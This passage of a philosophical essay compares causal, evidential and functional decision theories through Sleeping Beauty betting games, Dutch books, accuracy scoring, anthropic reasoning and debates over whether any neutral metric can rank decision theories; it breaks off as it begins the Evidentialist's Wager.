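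It may seem that each camp wins under the payoffs that suit it. But Beauty's belief about the coin doesn't fix the price she will pay. She also has to decide what buying now has to do with her other waking. On CDT, she considers only the ticket in front of her, since buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. On EDT, buying now is strong evidence that she buys at the other waking too, because she reasons there from the same information. If every ticket counts, there are four kinds of buyer:

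- Thirder with CDT: 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × *c* = 1/3 − *c*, so she pays up to 1/3.
- Halfer with EDT: 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × 2*c* = 1/2 − 3*c*/2, so she pays up to 1/3.
- Halfer with CDT: 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* = 1/2 − *c*, so she pays up to 1/2.
- Thirder with EDT: 1/3 × (1 − *c*) − 2/3 × 2*c* = 1/3 − 5*c*/3, so she pays up to 1/5.

The number of wakings can affect these calculations at two steps. A thirder counts both tails wakings when she forms her belief, and an evidential theorist counts both when she works out her losses. So a causal thirder counts both wakings only at the first step, an evidential halfer only at the second, an evidential thirder at both steps, and a causal halfer at neither.

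The same two believers also get the price right when the researchers draw lots. A causal thirder then gives 1/3 each to heads, tails with a ticket that counts, and tails with a ticket the researchers will refund, so she pays up to 1/2. A causal halfer gives these cases 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so she pays up to 2/3.

| | Every ticket counts | One ticket per experiment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price ex ante | 1/3 | 1/2 |
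| Thirder with CDT | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder with EDT | 1/5 | 1/3 |

So a causal halfer can't solve her problem by asking for payoffs that count once per experiment. She would have to change her decision theory. And an onlooker who sees Beauty pay 33 cents can't tell whether she is a thirder, because the amount she pays depends on both her belief and her decision theory.

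### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book should be more damaging than a bad average, because it loses money however the coin lands. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. Conitzer lays out its gains and losses, which in dollars are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −$15 | $15 |
| Monday's bet on heads | $10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | No bet | −$10 |
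| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

On Sunday everyone thinks the first bet is fair. A causal halfer thinks the later bets are fair too, and will accept them all if paid a few cents. An evidential halfer refuses the later bets when she wakes, because she expects to gain $10 if the coin landed heads and lose $20 if it landed tails. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed this out in 2002.

A Dutch book proves little if the bookmaker uses information that his customer lacks. Joseph Halpern proposed one against thirders that has this flaw. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she accepts a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, so she loses $5 overall either way. But if the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Mondays, and she knows this, she can infer the day from the offer. Her probability for heads then goes back to 1/2, and she refuses.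 If he offers it at every waking, she wins $10 twice after tails and ends up $5 ahead.

Hitchcock's solution was to have the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and take the same drug, so that he knows no more than she does. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, instead requires the offers to match what Beauty expects, because a bookmaker could mislead her without meaning to.

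Briggs then gives a book that meets this requirement and guarantees that evidential thirders lose money. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. At each waking she takes a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She loses $5 overall either way. An evidential thirder thinks the waking bet is fair because she counts the winnings from both tails wakings, and 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 is zero. She pays 80 cents for each dollar she would collect on tails, just as she would pay only 20 cents for the ticket on heads.

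The other two kinds of believer are safe. Briggs proves that no book of this kind can catch someone who accepts a bet exactly when

Σ *P*(*w*) × *N*(*w*) × *X*(*w*) > 0,

where the sum runs over the ways *w* the experiment might go, *P* is their probability before anyone counts wakings, *N* is the number of wakings and *X* is what the bet pays at each one. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both bet this way. The proof compares such a person with an imagined one who bets only once in each *w*, for stakes scaled up by the number of wakings. An older theorem protects the imagined bettor, and Briggs shows that any book against the real one could be turned into a book against her.

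Briggs concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. Dutch books can therefore settle Sleeping Beauty only for someone who has already settled Newcomb's problem.

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. He drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both days. One coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black, and another decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a bet that returns $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

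| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $22 | −$20 |
| Later bets | −$24 | $9 + $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. The rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Each order includes exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree on 1/3 for each. She is offered a bet that wins $9 if the other room is black and loses $24 if it is grey. A causal theorist refuses, because the expected value is 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24, a loss of $2. An evidential theorist takes her choice in the white room as a sign of what she does in the black one, so if there is a black room she expects to win $9 twice. She accepts, because her expected value is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24, a gain of $4. She would reason the same way in a black room.

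Before the experiment she can see that this habit will lose her $3 on average, since she wins $18 half the time and loses $24 half the time. In a white room, her calculation leaves out the case where the rooms are black and then grey, and in a black room it leaves out white and then grey. Both calculations include the two winning cases, but each includes only one of the two losing cases. Eva was in a similar position in Wells's game with the light, where buying the box looked better under either signal but worse before she saw one.

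An evidential theorist could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that we can add a brain examination showing that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. He also removes the amnesia by replacing Beauty's two wakings with two women who have identical minds and share a bank account. The Dutch book is a problem for evidential decision theory, but halfers and thirders agree about every probability in it, so it can't show which of them is right.

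### When the wrong belief pays

James Shaw wanted to test beliefs with richer games than simple bets, and in 2013 he designed one that favours halfers. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and at each waking she presses Left or Right. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets $100 if she always pressed Left and $200 if she always pressed Right. If she pressed both, she gets $200 if she began with Left and $100 if she began with Right. She is sure that she presses the same button at all her other wakings, but she doesn't treat her present choice as evidence of which button that is.

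A causal thirder gives each of the five possible wakings a probability of 1/5. A causal halfer gives 1/2 to heads and 1/8 to each of the four tails wakings. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Other wakings Left: press Left | Other wakings Left: press Right | Other wakings Right: press Left | Other wakings Right: press Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | $160 | $180 | $180 | $200 |
| Halfer | $250 | $187.50 | $262.50 | $200 |

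So the thirder always presses Right and collects $200, while the halfer always presses Left and averages $250. Shaw argues that a thirder goes wrong here on EDT as well.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, answers with a game that has no coin. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about one's own situation, such as what day it is now.) Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she presses Left at the other two wakings, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing it now raises her payout from nothing to $100. So on CDT she presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have got $200 by pressing Left every time.

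Nobody disputes that in this game she should assign each day a probability of 1/3. She loses because she fails to coordinate with herself at the other wakings.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. If it lands heads, which it does 99 percent of the time, she plays the same game. If it lands tails, she gets $100 for each press of Left. A causal theorist with the correct probabilities presses Right every time and averages $99. Someone who has the probabilities backwards, and thinks tails is 99 percent likely, presses Left every time and averages $201. Her plainly wrong belief makes her richer, and Shaw's halfer could be richer for the same sort of reason.

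One can blame CDT for this, and Conitzer admits that the game gives evidential theorists some support. But a causal theorist who may choose at random need not do so badly. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls a policy ratifiable if it is causally best assuming the agent follows it. In the game without a coin, always pressing Right is ratifiable, but always pressing Left isn't. Pressing Right with a probability of about 15 percent is also ratifiable, because the two buttons are then equally good, and it averages about $221. The same beliefs and decision theory therefore allow policies worth $100 and $221, so the payout is a poor guide to the beliefs.

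### Payoffs that add up

Conitzer next considers games with nothing to coordinate. He calls a game additive if Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and if each choice adds separately to the total payout. The ticket is an additive game under both ways of settling it. He proves that a causal thirder maximises her ex ante payout in every additive game.

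The proof works because, seen from Sunday, Beauty's choice at a waking matters in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it, and a thirder's credence that she is now at that waking is proportional to the same probability. So the choice that looks best to her at each waking is also best overall. A halfer splits the probability of tails between two wakings and gives each too little weight.

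A causal halfer sometimes earns less than she could. In the ordinary experiment, suppose pressing Left pays $3 at a heads waking and pressing Right pays $2 at each tails waking. A causal halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she presses Left and averages $1.50 per experiment. Always pressing Right would average $2, because it pays twice after tails. The evidential halfer presses Right here, but she also falls short in additive games where she wakes in different rooms and reasons from one to the other, as in the book with the coloured rooms.

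This is the strongest payoff-based result in favour of thirders, and it is general, but Conitzer doesn't call it decisive. He says one might well argue that Beauty, once awake, should maximise her expected payout according to her current beliefs, regardless of what looked best on Sunday. For thirders, acting on current beliefs and following the best Sunday plan coincide in additive games, which he calls "a nice property", but a determined halfer would probably accept the mismatch rather than give up other commitments. He also can't rule out that some other natural class of games favours halfers, though he doubts it.

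Halfers are less comfortable with this reply than Conitzer suggests. Their main argument is that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes, so it is odd that the plan that looked best on Sunday no longer does. A causal halfer can say that on Sunday she was choosing for every waking, and now she is choosing only for this one. But that explanation relies on CDT, so she has a reason to doubt either her decision theory or her belief, and no reason to doubt one rather than the other.

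Conitzer looks for a cleaner test by imagining a Beauty who gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few minutes. Her choices would reveal what she believes, unaffected by concern for her other wakings. But this test would hardly differ from asking her for her probability. To say which belief did better, a critic would still have to add up the chocolate across wakings, which means counting every waking, as thirders do. Conitzer ends by hoping that many small pieces of evidence will gradually favor one side.

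The 2024 paper works in the opposite direction. As its title indicates, it takes the policy with the best ex ante value as the target and asks whether a causal theorist could arrive at it by adjusting her self-locating beliefs (her beliefs about where or when she is). One illustration is the causal theorist who takes only one of Newcomb's boxes because she may be the predictor's simulation. The paper uses the name Generalised Thirding for the thirder's way of spreading belief over possible situations, which it traces to 1997 work by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

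This project chooses beliefs for the policy they lead to, so a halfer couldn't treat its success as evidence about what to believe. Causal theorists may also object to its target, ex ante value, because the paper defines it evidentially and so counts the million that usually comes with one-boxing toward the value of that policy. This makes no difference in Sleeping Beauty, because the coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's policy.

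### Dropping the probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes asking only what Beauty should do, not what she should believe. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes one's own existence or position into account.) He starts from assumptions both camps accept: the coin is fair, her wakings are exactly alike, and she knows what she wants. She works out in advance which policy would best serve her aims and then follows it.

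How much Beauty should pay for the ticket depends on her aims. Armstrong prices a coupon that pays £1 on tails, but his results also apply to the ticket on heads. If all of Beauty's winnings go to one cause, or she cares about the total wellbeing of everyone who wakes, two losses after tails are twice as bad as one, so she should pay at most 1/3. If she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as separate people and cares about their average wellbeing, two people who each lose *c* are no worse off on average than one person who loses *c*, so she should pay up to 1/2.

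Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong examines it in a version of the problem without a Sunday, where a machine creates one woman after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms. He calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and after heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. A woman who cares only about her own body neither gains nor loses anything in a heads world that contains only the other woman. A woman who cares about whoever has her mind will care about whichever woman exists after heads, but only about herself after tails.

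| What she cares about | Result after heads | Result after tails | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, or everyone's total wellbeing | 1 − *c* | −2*c* | 1/3 |
| Average wellbeing of those who wake | 1 − *c* | −*c* | 1/2 |
| Her own body | 1 − *c* or 0, equally likely | −*c* | 1/3 |
| Whoever has her mind, and only herself if there are two | 1 − *c* | −*c* | 1/2 |

Armstrong concludes that Dutch books against halfers rely on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty's selves care about one another. The assumption is natural in the ordinary story, because the money from both days goes into one bank account, but much less natural for two strangers in separate rooms.

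Armstrong's method is neutral between halfers and thirders because it never uses the probability they disagree about, but it isn't neutral between decision theories. Beauty has to stick to the habit she would have chosen beforehand, which a causal theorist may refuse to do. To get the selfish results, Armstrong also has to assume that people should choose the same way in any two situations that offer the same possible combinations of choices with the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal theorist could object that this assumption tacitly relies on evidential reasoning. He replies that everyone, including causal theorists, would want other people and their own future copies to follow the rule. But a causal theorist can want others to follow a rule and see no reason to follow it herself, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

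Armstrong describes his theory as the version of FDT for anthropic problems. He claims that following it brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of choice. A halfer could accept every price in the table and still wonder how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool here, because the usual ways of interpreting it (long-run frequencies, calibration and betting) each give different answers depending on whether one counts wakings or experiments.

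### Grading Beauty's accuracy

Someone with no money at stake may still want her beliefs to be close to the truth. In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) tried to settle the dispute on that basis. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's degree of belief in a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score is better.

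Squaring the differences gives a forecaster a reason to report the probability he believes. Suppose he thinks rain is 80 percent likely. If his penalty were the plain difference, he would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80 percent and 0.20 for saying 100 percent, so he would do better to exaggerate. With squared differences, he expects 0.16 for saying 80 percent and 0.20 for saying 100 percent, so he does best to say 80 percent.

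Let *p* be Beauty's probability for heads. After heads she makes one error of (1 − *p*)². After tails she makes an error of *p*² at each of two wakings. If we add up her errors, the expected total is

1/2 × (1 − *p*)² + 1/2 × 2*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is 1/3. If we average them within each experiment, the two errors after tails count as one, and the expected score is

1/2 × (1 − *p*)² + 1/2 × *p*²,

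which is lowest when *p* is 1/2. Kierland and Monton's figures for the two answers are:

| | Errors summed over wakings | Errors averaged within each experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty says 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Beauty says 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Summing the accuracy scores corresponds to paying out on every ticket, and averaging them corresponds to drawing lots for the one ticket that counts, so the two methods produce the same split as the tickets did.

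Kierland and Monton give a reason for each method. Beauty might care about all of her opinions, in which case a mistake she makes twice is worse than one she makes once. If she cares only about the opinion she has now, her best estimate of its error is her average error over the wakings this could be, since she doesn't know which one it is. They find neither reason conclusive and think both goals are permissible. In a footnote they compare the situation to Newcomb's problem, where the two answers also come from rival theories.

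Briggs thinks the choice between summing and averaging errors should depend on one's decision theory. The aim, as with the forecaster, is a score that gives nobody an incentive to report something she doesn't believe. On CDT, Beauty's answer now causes only the error she makes now. If we sum the errors, causal thirders and causal halfers both expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If we average them, a causal thirder expects to do best by saying 1/2, because she thinks it two-thirds likely that her present answer carries only half weight. On EDT, averaging gives both thirders and halfers a reason to be honest, while summing gives a halfer a reason to say 1/3. So Briggs recommends that causal theorists sum and evidential theorists average, and again concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers.

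But a scoring rule that rewards honest reporting can't by itself show whose answer is right. If the scoring method suits her decision theory, a halfer or a thirder expects her own answer to score best. Briggs gets a winner only by weighting the errors with the probabilities Beauty had before locating herself in the experiment, 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. A halfer who has declined to judge her bets from the point of view she had on Sunday can decline to judge her accuracy from there too.

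*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* also disputes the tie, arguing that halfing is dominated on average accuracy and thirding isn't. It needs a stronger idea of dominance than the usual one, on which an answer is dominated if some other answer is at least as accurate however the coin lands, and more accurate in at least one case. Moving from 1/2 towards 1/3 fails that test because it reduces the error after tails but increases it after heads. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on whether a halfer has reason to accept the axiom in the title.

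### Arguments that need no payoffs

Briggs also makes a case for thirders that doesn't depend on decision theory. In a variation by Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a second coin decides the order. Suppose she wakes and sees red. By the usual halfer rule, she discards any way the experiment could have gone that includes no red waking. This eliminates heads with blue on Monday and leaves three equally likely possibilities, only one of which has heads, so her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing blue would have had the same effect. A halfer therefore has to change her probability on seeing a colour that has nothing to do with the first coin, while a thirder stays at 1/3 throughout.

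Some halfers avoid this by changing the rule. Conitzer describes a version in which Beauty treats her present waking as chosen at random from the wakings in her experiment. If the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was red, she was certain to see red at her only waking. If the coin landed tails, she had only an even chance of seeing red at a random waking. With these weights, her probability for heads stays at 1/2. So the coloured paper counts against some halfers, but not those who use this rule.

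Ackermans tries to rule out the remaining ways to avoid the answer 1/3 by adding a dream to the experiment. On both Monday and Tuesday mornings, Beauty has a lucid dream in which she knows all about the experiment but not what day it is. In the dream, she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a probability of 1/4. The researchers then wake her in the afternoon unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When she wakes, she rules out that combination, and the ordinary rule for updating beliefs gives heads a probability of 1/3.

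It is hard to see what a halfer could reject in this. The more promising reply is that the original Beauty has no such dream. There was never a time when, for all she knew, she might have been asleep on Tuesday, so waking doesn't rule that out. Ackermans maintains that the two cases are alike in every way that matters. If so, the halfer is wrong, and we can show this without bets or accuracy scores. But halfers and thirders disagree about whether the conclusion carries over from one case to the other.

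### The presumptuous philosopher

The same choice of what to count arises when the extra observers are other people. Kierland and Monton imagine that God creates a duplicate of Beauty after tails instead of waking her again. Thirder reasoning again gives heads 1/3, and with 999 duplicates it gives 1/1000. Worse, someone who gives even a tiny probability to the theory that the world splits into a billion copies every second would have to become nearly certain of it as the seconds passed. Arntzenius, who accepts 1/3 in the duplication case, avoids this by giving the splitting theory a probability of exactly zero. Kierland and Monton find this unreasonable, since God might come to earth and announce that the theory was true. They conclude that Beauty should say 1/2 in the duplication case because, as someone seeking the truth, she has no reason to care about other people's errors.

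The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general rules behind the two answers, though Armstrong words them slightly differently. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reasons as if she were randomly chosen from the observers in that world. She has to decide who belongs to this group, her "reference class". Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist, given her evidence. Self-sampling gives the halfer's answer to Sleeping Beauty and self-indication gives the thirder's.

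Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher is an objection to self-indication. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories. In one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and in the other, a trillion trillion trillion. Before they run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them that the larger universe is already all but certain to be the real one, because it contains a trillion trillion times as many observers he might be, and he will bet at those odds. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, he would still give odds of a billion billion to one on the larger.

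Armstrong specifies that there is one presumptuous philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If each universe contained exactly one, the extra observers would make no difference to him, because he would be no more likely to exist in the larger universe.

Suppose every philosopher guesses "larger" and has a rival who guesses "smaller". If we count every philosopher who might exist, all but one guess correctly, and nearly all their rivals are wrong. If we count each possible universe once, the philosophers are right in one of two equally likely universes, and the rivals are right in the other. If we average Brier scores within each universe, the philosopher's near certainty gives an expected error of about 1/2, compared with 1/4 for someone who gives each universe an even chance.

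Researchers could at least run the Sleeping Beauty experiment thousands of times, and halfers and thirders would agree on how many wakings followed heads. The philosopher and his critics have only one universe to observe. Sums over possible observers and over possible universes don't record actual events, so the physicists would have to decide which sum to trust before they could say whether he was reasoning well.

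Armstrong argues that how the philosopher should bet depends on his aims. If he is selfish, he should bet at even odds, because a trillion trillion winning copies are worth no more to him than one. If he cares about everyone's total wellbeing, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because all his copies will win along with him. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other bet with a small probability and an enormous prize. His argument covers how the philosopher should bet, but not how confident the physicists should be in the larger universe.

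Self-sampling has an awkward consequence of its own, the doomsday argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, that the two totals seem equally likely, and that a woman knows she is among the first 200 billion. If she reasons as if she were a random human, her chance of being that early is 1 in the shorter history and one in a thousand in the longer one. So she should think early extinction a thousand times more likely than long survival. Under self-indication, the longer history starts with a thousand times more weight, and the two effects cancel.

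Armstrong also turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger population, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally probable event occurs. Someone who cares about average wellbeing should prefer the second coupon, because it may pay out in a small population, where £1 raises the average more. If both events have a probability of 1/2 and the larger population is a thousand times the smaller, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her. She bets as though she feared extinction, but she assigns it the same probability as everyone else does. Someone who cares about total wellbeing would be indifferent between the coupons.

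## Is there a standard above the theories, or a fact to get right?

Beauty's most accurate answer is 1/3 if her errors are added up over wakings and 1/2 if they are averaged, so the answer depends on the scoring method. Caspar Oesterheld, who designed the boxes-for-sale example with Conitzer, thinks all of decision theory has the same problem. Each side finds its answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, and Oesterheld asks in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (2017) how anyone could settle the debate if scholars can't agree on the basics.

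In another post, *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Oesterheld argues that philosophers have no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, and no way to tell, even for a single problem, which of two theories does better. He suspects that finding a metric is "decision theory-complete", meaning that it is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to match plausible metrics with plausible theories.

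### Two scores for one experiment

One might reply that the payoffs are the metric, and that we could run the experiment. Take XOR Blackmail, in which an honest predictor demands $1,000 by letter only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or has termites and the owner won't. Recruit 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and suppose that half the houses in each group have termites, which cost $1,000,000. The average losses are:

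| | All homeowners | Homeowners who get the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Nobody disputes these figures. Refusers do slightly better in the first column, and FDT's supporters will use that one because it compares whole policies. Payers do far better in the second, and an evidential theorist will use that one because the woman deciding already has the letter. A causal theorist also refuses, but relies on neither column. Running the experiment with real people would confirm both columns without showing which one to use.

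The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "a better theory" could mean, which we can use to try out Oesterheld's matching of metrics with theories. We might ask whether a person would do better to choose as the theory recommends if a miracle overrode her character at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, that favours CDT, because the miracle comes too late for the predictor to have foreseen it. We might instead ask whether the people who in fact choose as the theory recommends do better than the rest, which favours EDT almost by definition. Or we might ask how people fare if they adopt the theory, where the answer depends on the problems they face. An evolutionary contest, like the one in *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment*, is a test of this last kind.

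Appealing to a learner's track record doesn't avoid the dispute. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that someone who chooses whatever has worked well before ends up acting on EDT. In Newcomb's problem, her record would contain the averages that the riches argument relies on, and a causal theorist would again deny that those averages measure what either choice achieved.

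Comparing theories only on fair problems shifts the disagreement to which problems are fair, and it is no easier to settle which problems are equivalent. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct, for any decision theory, a problem in which that theory does worse than some rival. One account of when two decision problems are equivalent would block this construction, but Skalse notes that it would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

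Even losing money doesn't always show that someone chose badly. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* describes buying a used sedan for $10,000, trading it plus $5 for a motorcycle, trading that plus $5 for a sports car, and selling the sports car back for $9,995. He is $15 poorer, but he may think that a good price for driving three vehicles in a week. People can also care about how risky or complicated their way of deciding is. This matters less for Newcomb's problem, where everyone agrees about what the woman wants.

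### Deciding how to decide

Adopting a decision theory is itself a choice, and choosing the one with the best expected results requires a decision theory to specify how to calculate them. Suppose a woman must settle on a theory after the predictor has made its forecast but before she sees the boxes. As with a binding commitment made after the scan, EDT's calculation favours a theory that recommends taking one box, and CDT's favours one that recommends taking both.

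She could look for a higher theory for choosing between methods of calculation. If she picks that theory by its expected results, she has to calculate those results somehow, and the two methods again give the same two answers. The regress stops only when she relies on a theory she hasn't chosen for its results. If that is the theory she already holds, it will recommend itself here, whichever of the two it is.

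In a post, Jesse Clifton and a co-author find a similar regress in the advice to do whatever has worked before. Going with your gut may be a good rule for judging people and a bad one for predicting share prices. We trust it in one area and not the other because of its record and because we have some idea of why it works. That idea needs support too. If the support is that our ways of forming beliefs have worked so far, we are relying on a track record again.

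Clifton's post illustrates this with Yudkowsky's point that we can't justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, by its past success without arguing in a circle. The hypothesis that the razor worked until a certain day in 2007 and then stopped fits the record up to that day as well as the hypothesis that it keeps working, and we dismiss the first because it is less simple.

Clifton and the co-author also think that arguments from sure losses prove less than people suppose. These arguments show that a person should choose as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, but not which set, or that she should decide by calculating expected utilities. Guarantees that a learner's results will approach the best possible don't help much either, since they assume that she can always try again, and some mistakes are permanent. They conclude that every justification ends in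 principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor. If so, we can't judge decision theories by how much money they make until we have accepted some principle about which money to count.

### Adjusting principles to verdicts

Philosophers have a method for choosing such principles without a neutral judge. A person starts with the principles she finds plausible and the verdicts she feels sure of about particular cases. When they conflict, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, continuing until everything fits. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. For instance, someone who is drawn to EDT but certain that the homeowner shouldn't pay what the letter demands must give up either the theory or that verdict.

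Some verdicts are common property. All three theories recommend taking a medicine because it cures, and Schwarz points out that causal and evidential theorists agree about binding oneself to one box before the forecast. These verdicts can't decide between the theories, because no theory denies them. The ones that could are in dispute:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
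| Two full, transparent boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, on the usual reading | Smoke |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| The Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take Left |

Each of the three theories disagrees with the other two in at least one case. A person who sided with the majority in every case would take one closed box, take both transparent ones, smoke, refuse the blackmailer and pay to avoid the bomb. None of the theories recommends that combination. Agreement between two theories is no evidence that they are right, but it isn't strange to find the combination appealing. Anyone who does must give up at least one of its verdicts to accept any of the three theories.

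Ordinary intuitions don't closely match the theories either. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of those who favoured one box were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box in a variation of the problem.

Philosophers also disagree about how much a disputed verdict should count. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein deny that recommending one box is enough to show that EDT has gone wrong, partly because the right answer to Newcomb's problem is still controversial. They add that FDT also recommends one box, but without treating acts as news in the way EDT does. Levinstein and Soares had earlier suggested, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that neither CDT nor EDT has won general acceptance partly because philosophers disagree about the solutions to these cases.

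Clifton's post raises a deeper objection. If we judge acts by their consequences, it isn't clear why the acts a rule recommends should count for or against it, and counting them looks like giving up on judging by consequences. I think this objection is too quick for Newcomb's problem, where the parties agree that consequences matter and disagree about which sense of "if" to use in working them out. A firm verdict about a case may be the best indication a person has of which sense she meant all along.

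If the method succeeds, it gives a person a set of principles and verdicts that she can defend as a whole. It also lets her show others that two of their own opinions conflict. It doesn't guarantee that two careful people will reach the same conclusions. Most of the decision theorists surveyed in 2020 favoured two boxes, but anyone who treats the majority view as the method's result has to explain why the minority view, reached by the same method, doesn't count.

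### Denying that there is a right answer

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* takes the failure to converge as a clue that no fact settles which decision theory is best. On this view, the dispute is like an argument about the best programming language, not one about the chemical structure of benzene. Similarly, people use whichever formal model of a computer suits their question, without asking which is the true one.

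According to the post, we are confident to the contrary because all the ways of spelling out "does better" agree in ordinary life. To show how intuition can fail outside ordinary life, the post introduces Floating Decision Theory, which matches CDT except that it advises people who fall off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be a better outcome than falling, but we don't admire the theory for recommending it, because a falling person can't choose to float. The post argues that Newcomb's problem has a hidden version of this flaw. If the predictor can't be wrong, then the choice the woman doesn't make was never physically possible, yet the story asks us to treat both choices as open.

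A commenter replies that one should float if one could, and that a theory isn't defective just because the option never arises. This seems right about floating, but the commenter doesn't say what to hold fixed when we imagine the woman choosing differently. The argument is also weaker when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, or 51 percent, because such a record rules out neither choice.

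The realist's reply in the comments uses the comparison with chemistry to argue the opposite. Before anyone knew about elements and molecules, people thought about materials in terms of the four classical elements, alchemy, cooking or metalworking. Each approach worked for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then modern chemistry proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. Decision theory has already had similar successes, such as probability theory and the theory of games, so the present confusion may only mean that the next one hasn't come yet.

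Another commenter thinks that this reply changes the subject. Chemistry could win because people wanted useful materials and could tell when they had them. Decision theories could win in the same way if the aim were to design agents who do well at some stated task. But people who argue about Newcomb's problem mostly seem to be arguing about what is rational to do, whatever anyone is trying to build. A third commenter expected research to show that some theories are better than others for anyone able to apply them, and got the same response, which was to ask what criterion makes them better.

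So the realist's comparison gives us a reason to keep looking but no way to recognise the answer. Anti-realism also has a gap. In his post, the anti-realist says that once we state precisely what we want from a decision theory, nothing is left to debate. Yet Greene and Schwarz can agree about how every precisely described experiment would turn out and still disagree about what the woman should do. Either they are confused or a question remains. The anti-realist acknowledges that he hasn't proved they are confused, and claims only a strong case at first sight. He adds that even if English speakers turned out to have a hidden criterion in mind, this would tell us about our language and nothing important about the world.

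If anti-realism is right, there is nothing for a neutral test to detect, and the long failure to find one needs no further explanation. Questions with a precisely stated purpose, such as the engineer's, still have definite answers. The purpose of the woman in front of the boxes is less precise. She wants to leave with as much money as possible, but the two sides disagree about what that means. Clifton's post suggests that she can still reflect on which principles of choice she finds most compelling, as people who doubt that there are moral facts do with moral principles.

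### Dividing one's confidence

She might instead suppose that there is a right answer and admit that she doesn't know it. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, ask what such a person should do, and they begin with a Newcomb problem about saving lives. A visible box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A closed box holds ten doses if the predictor forecast that she would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

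- One box, on EDT: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
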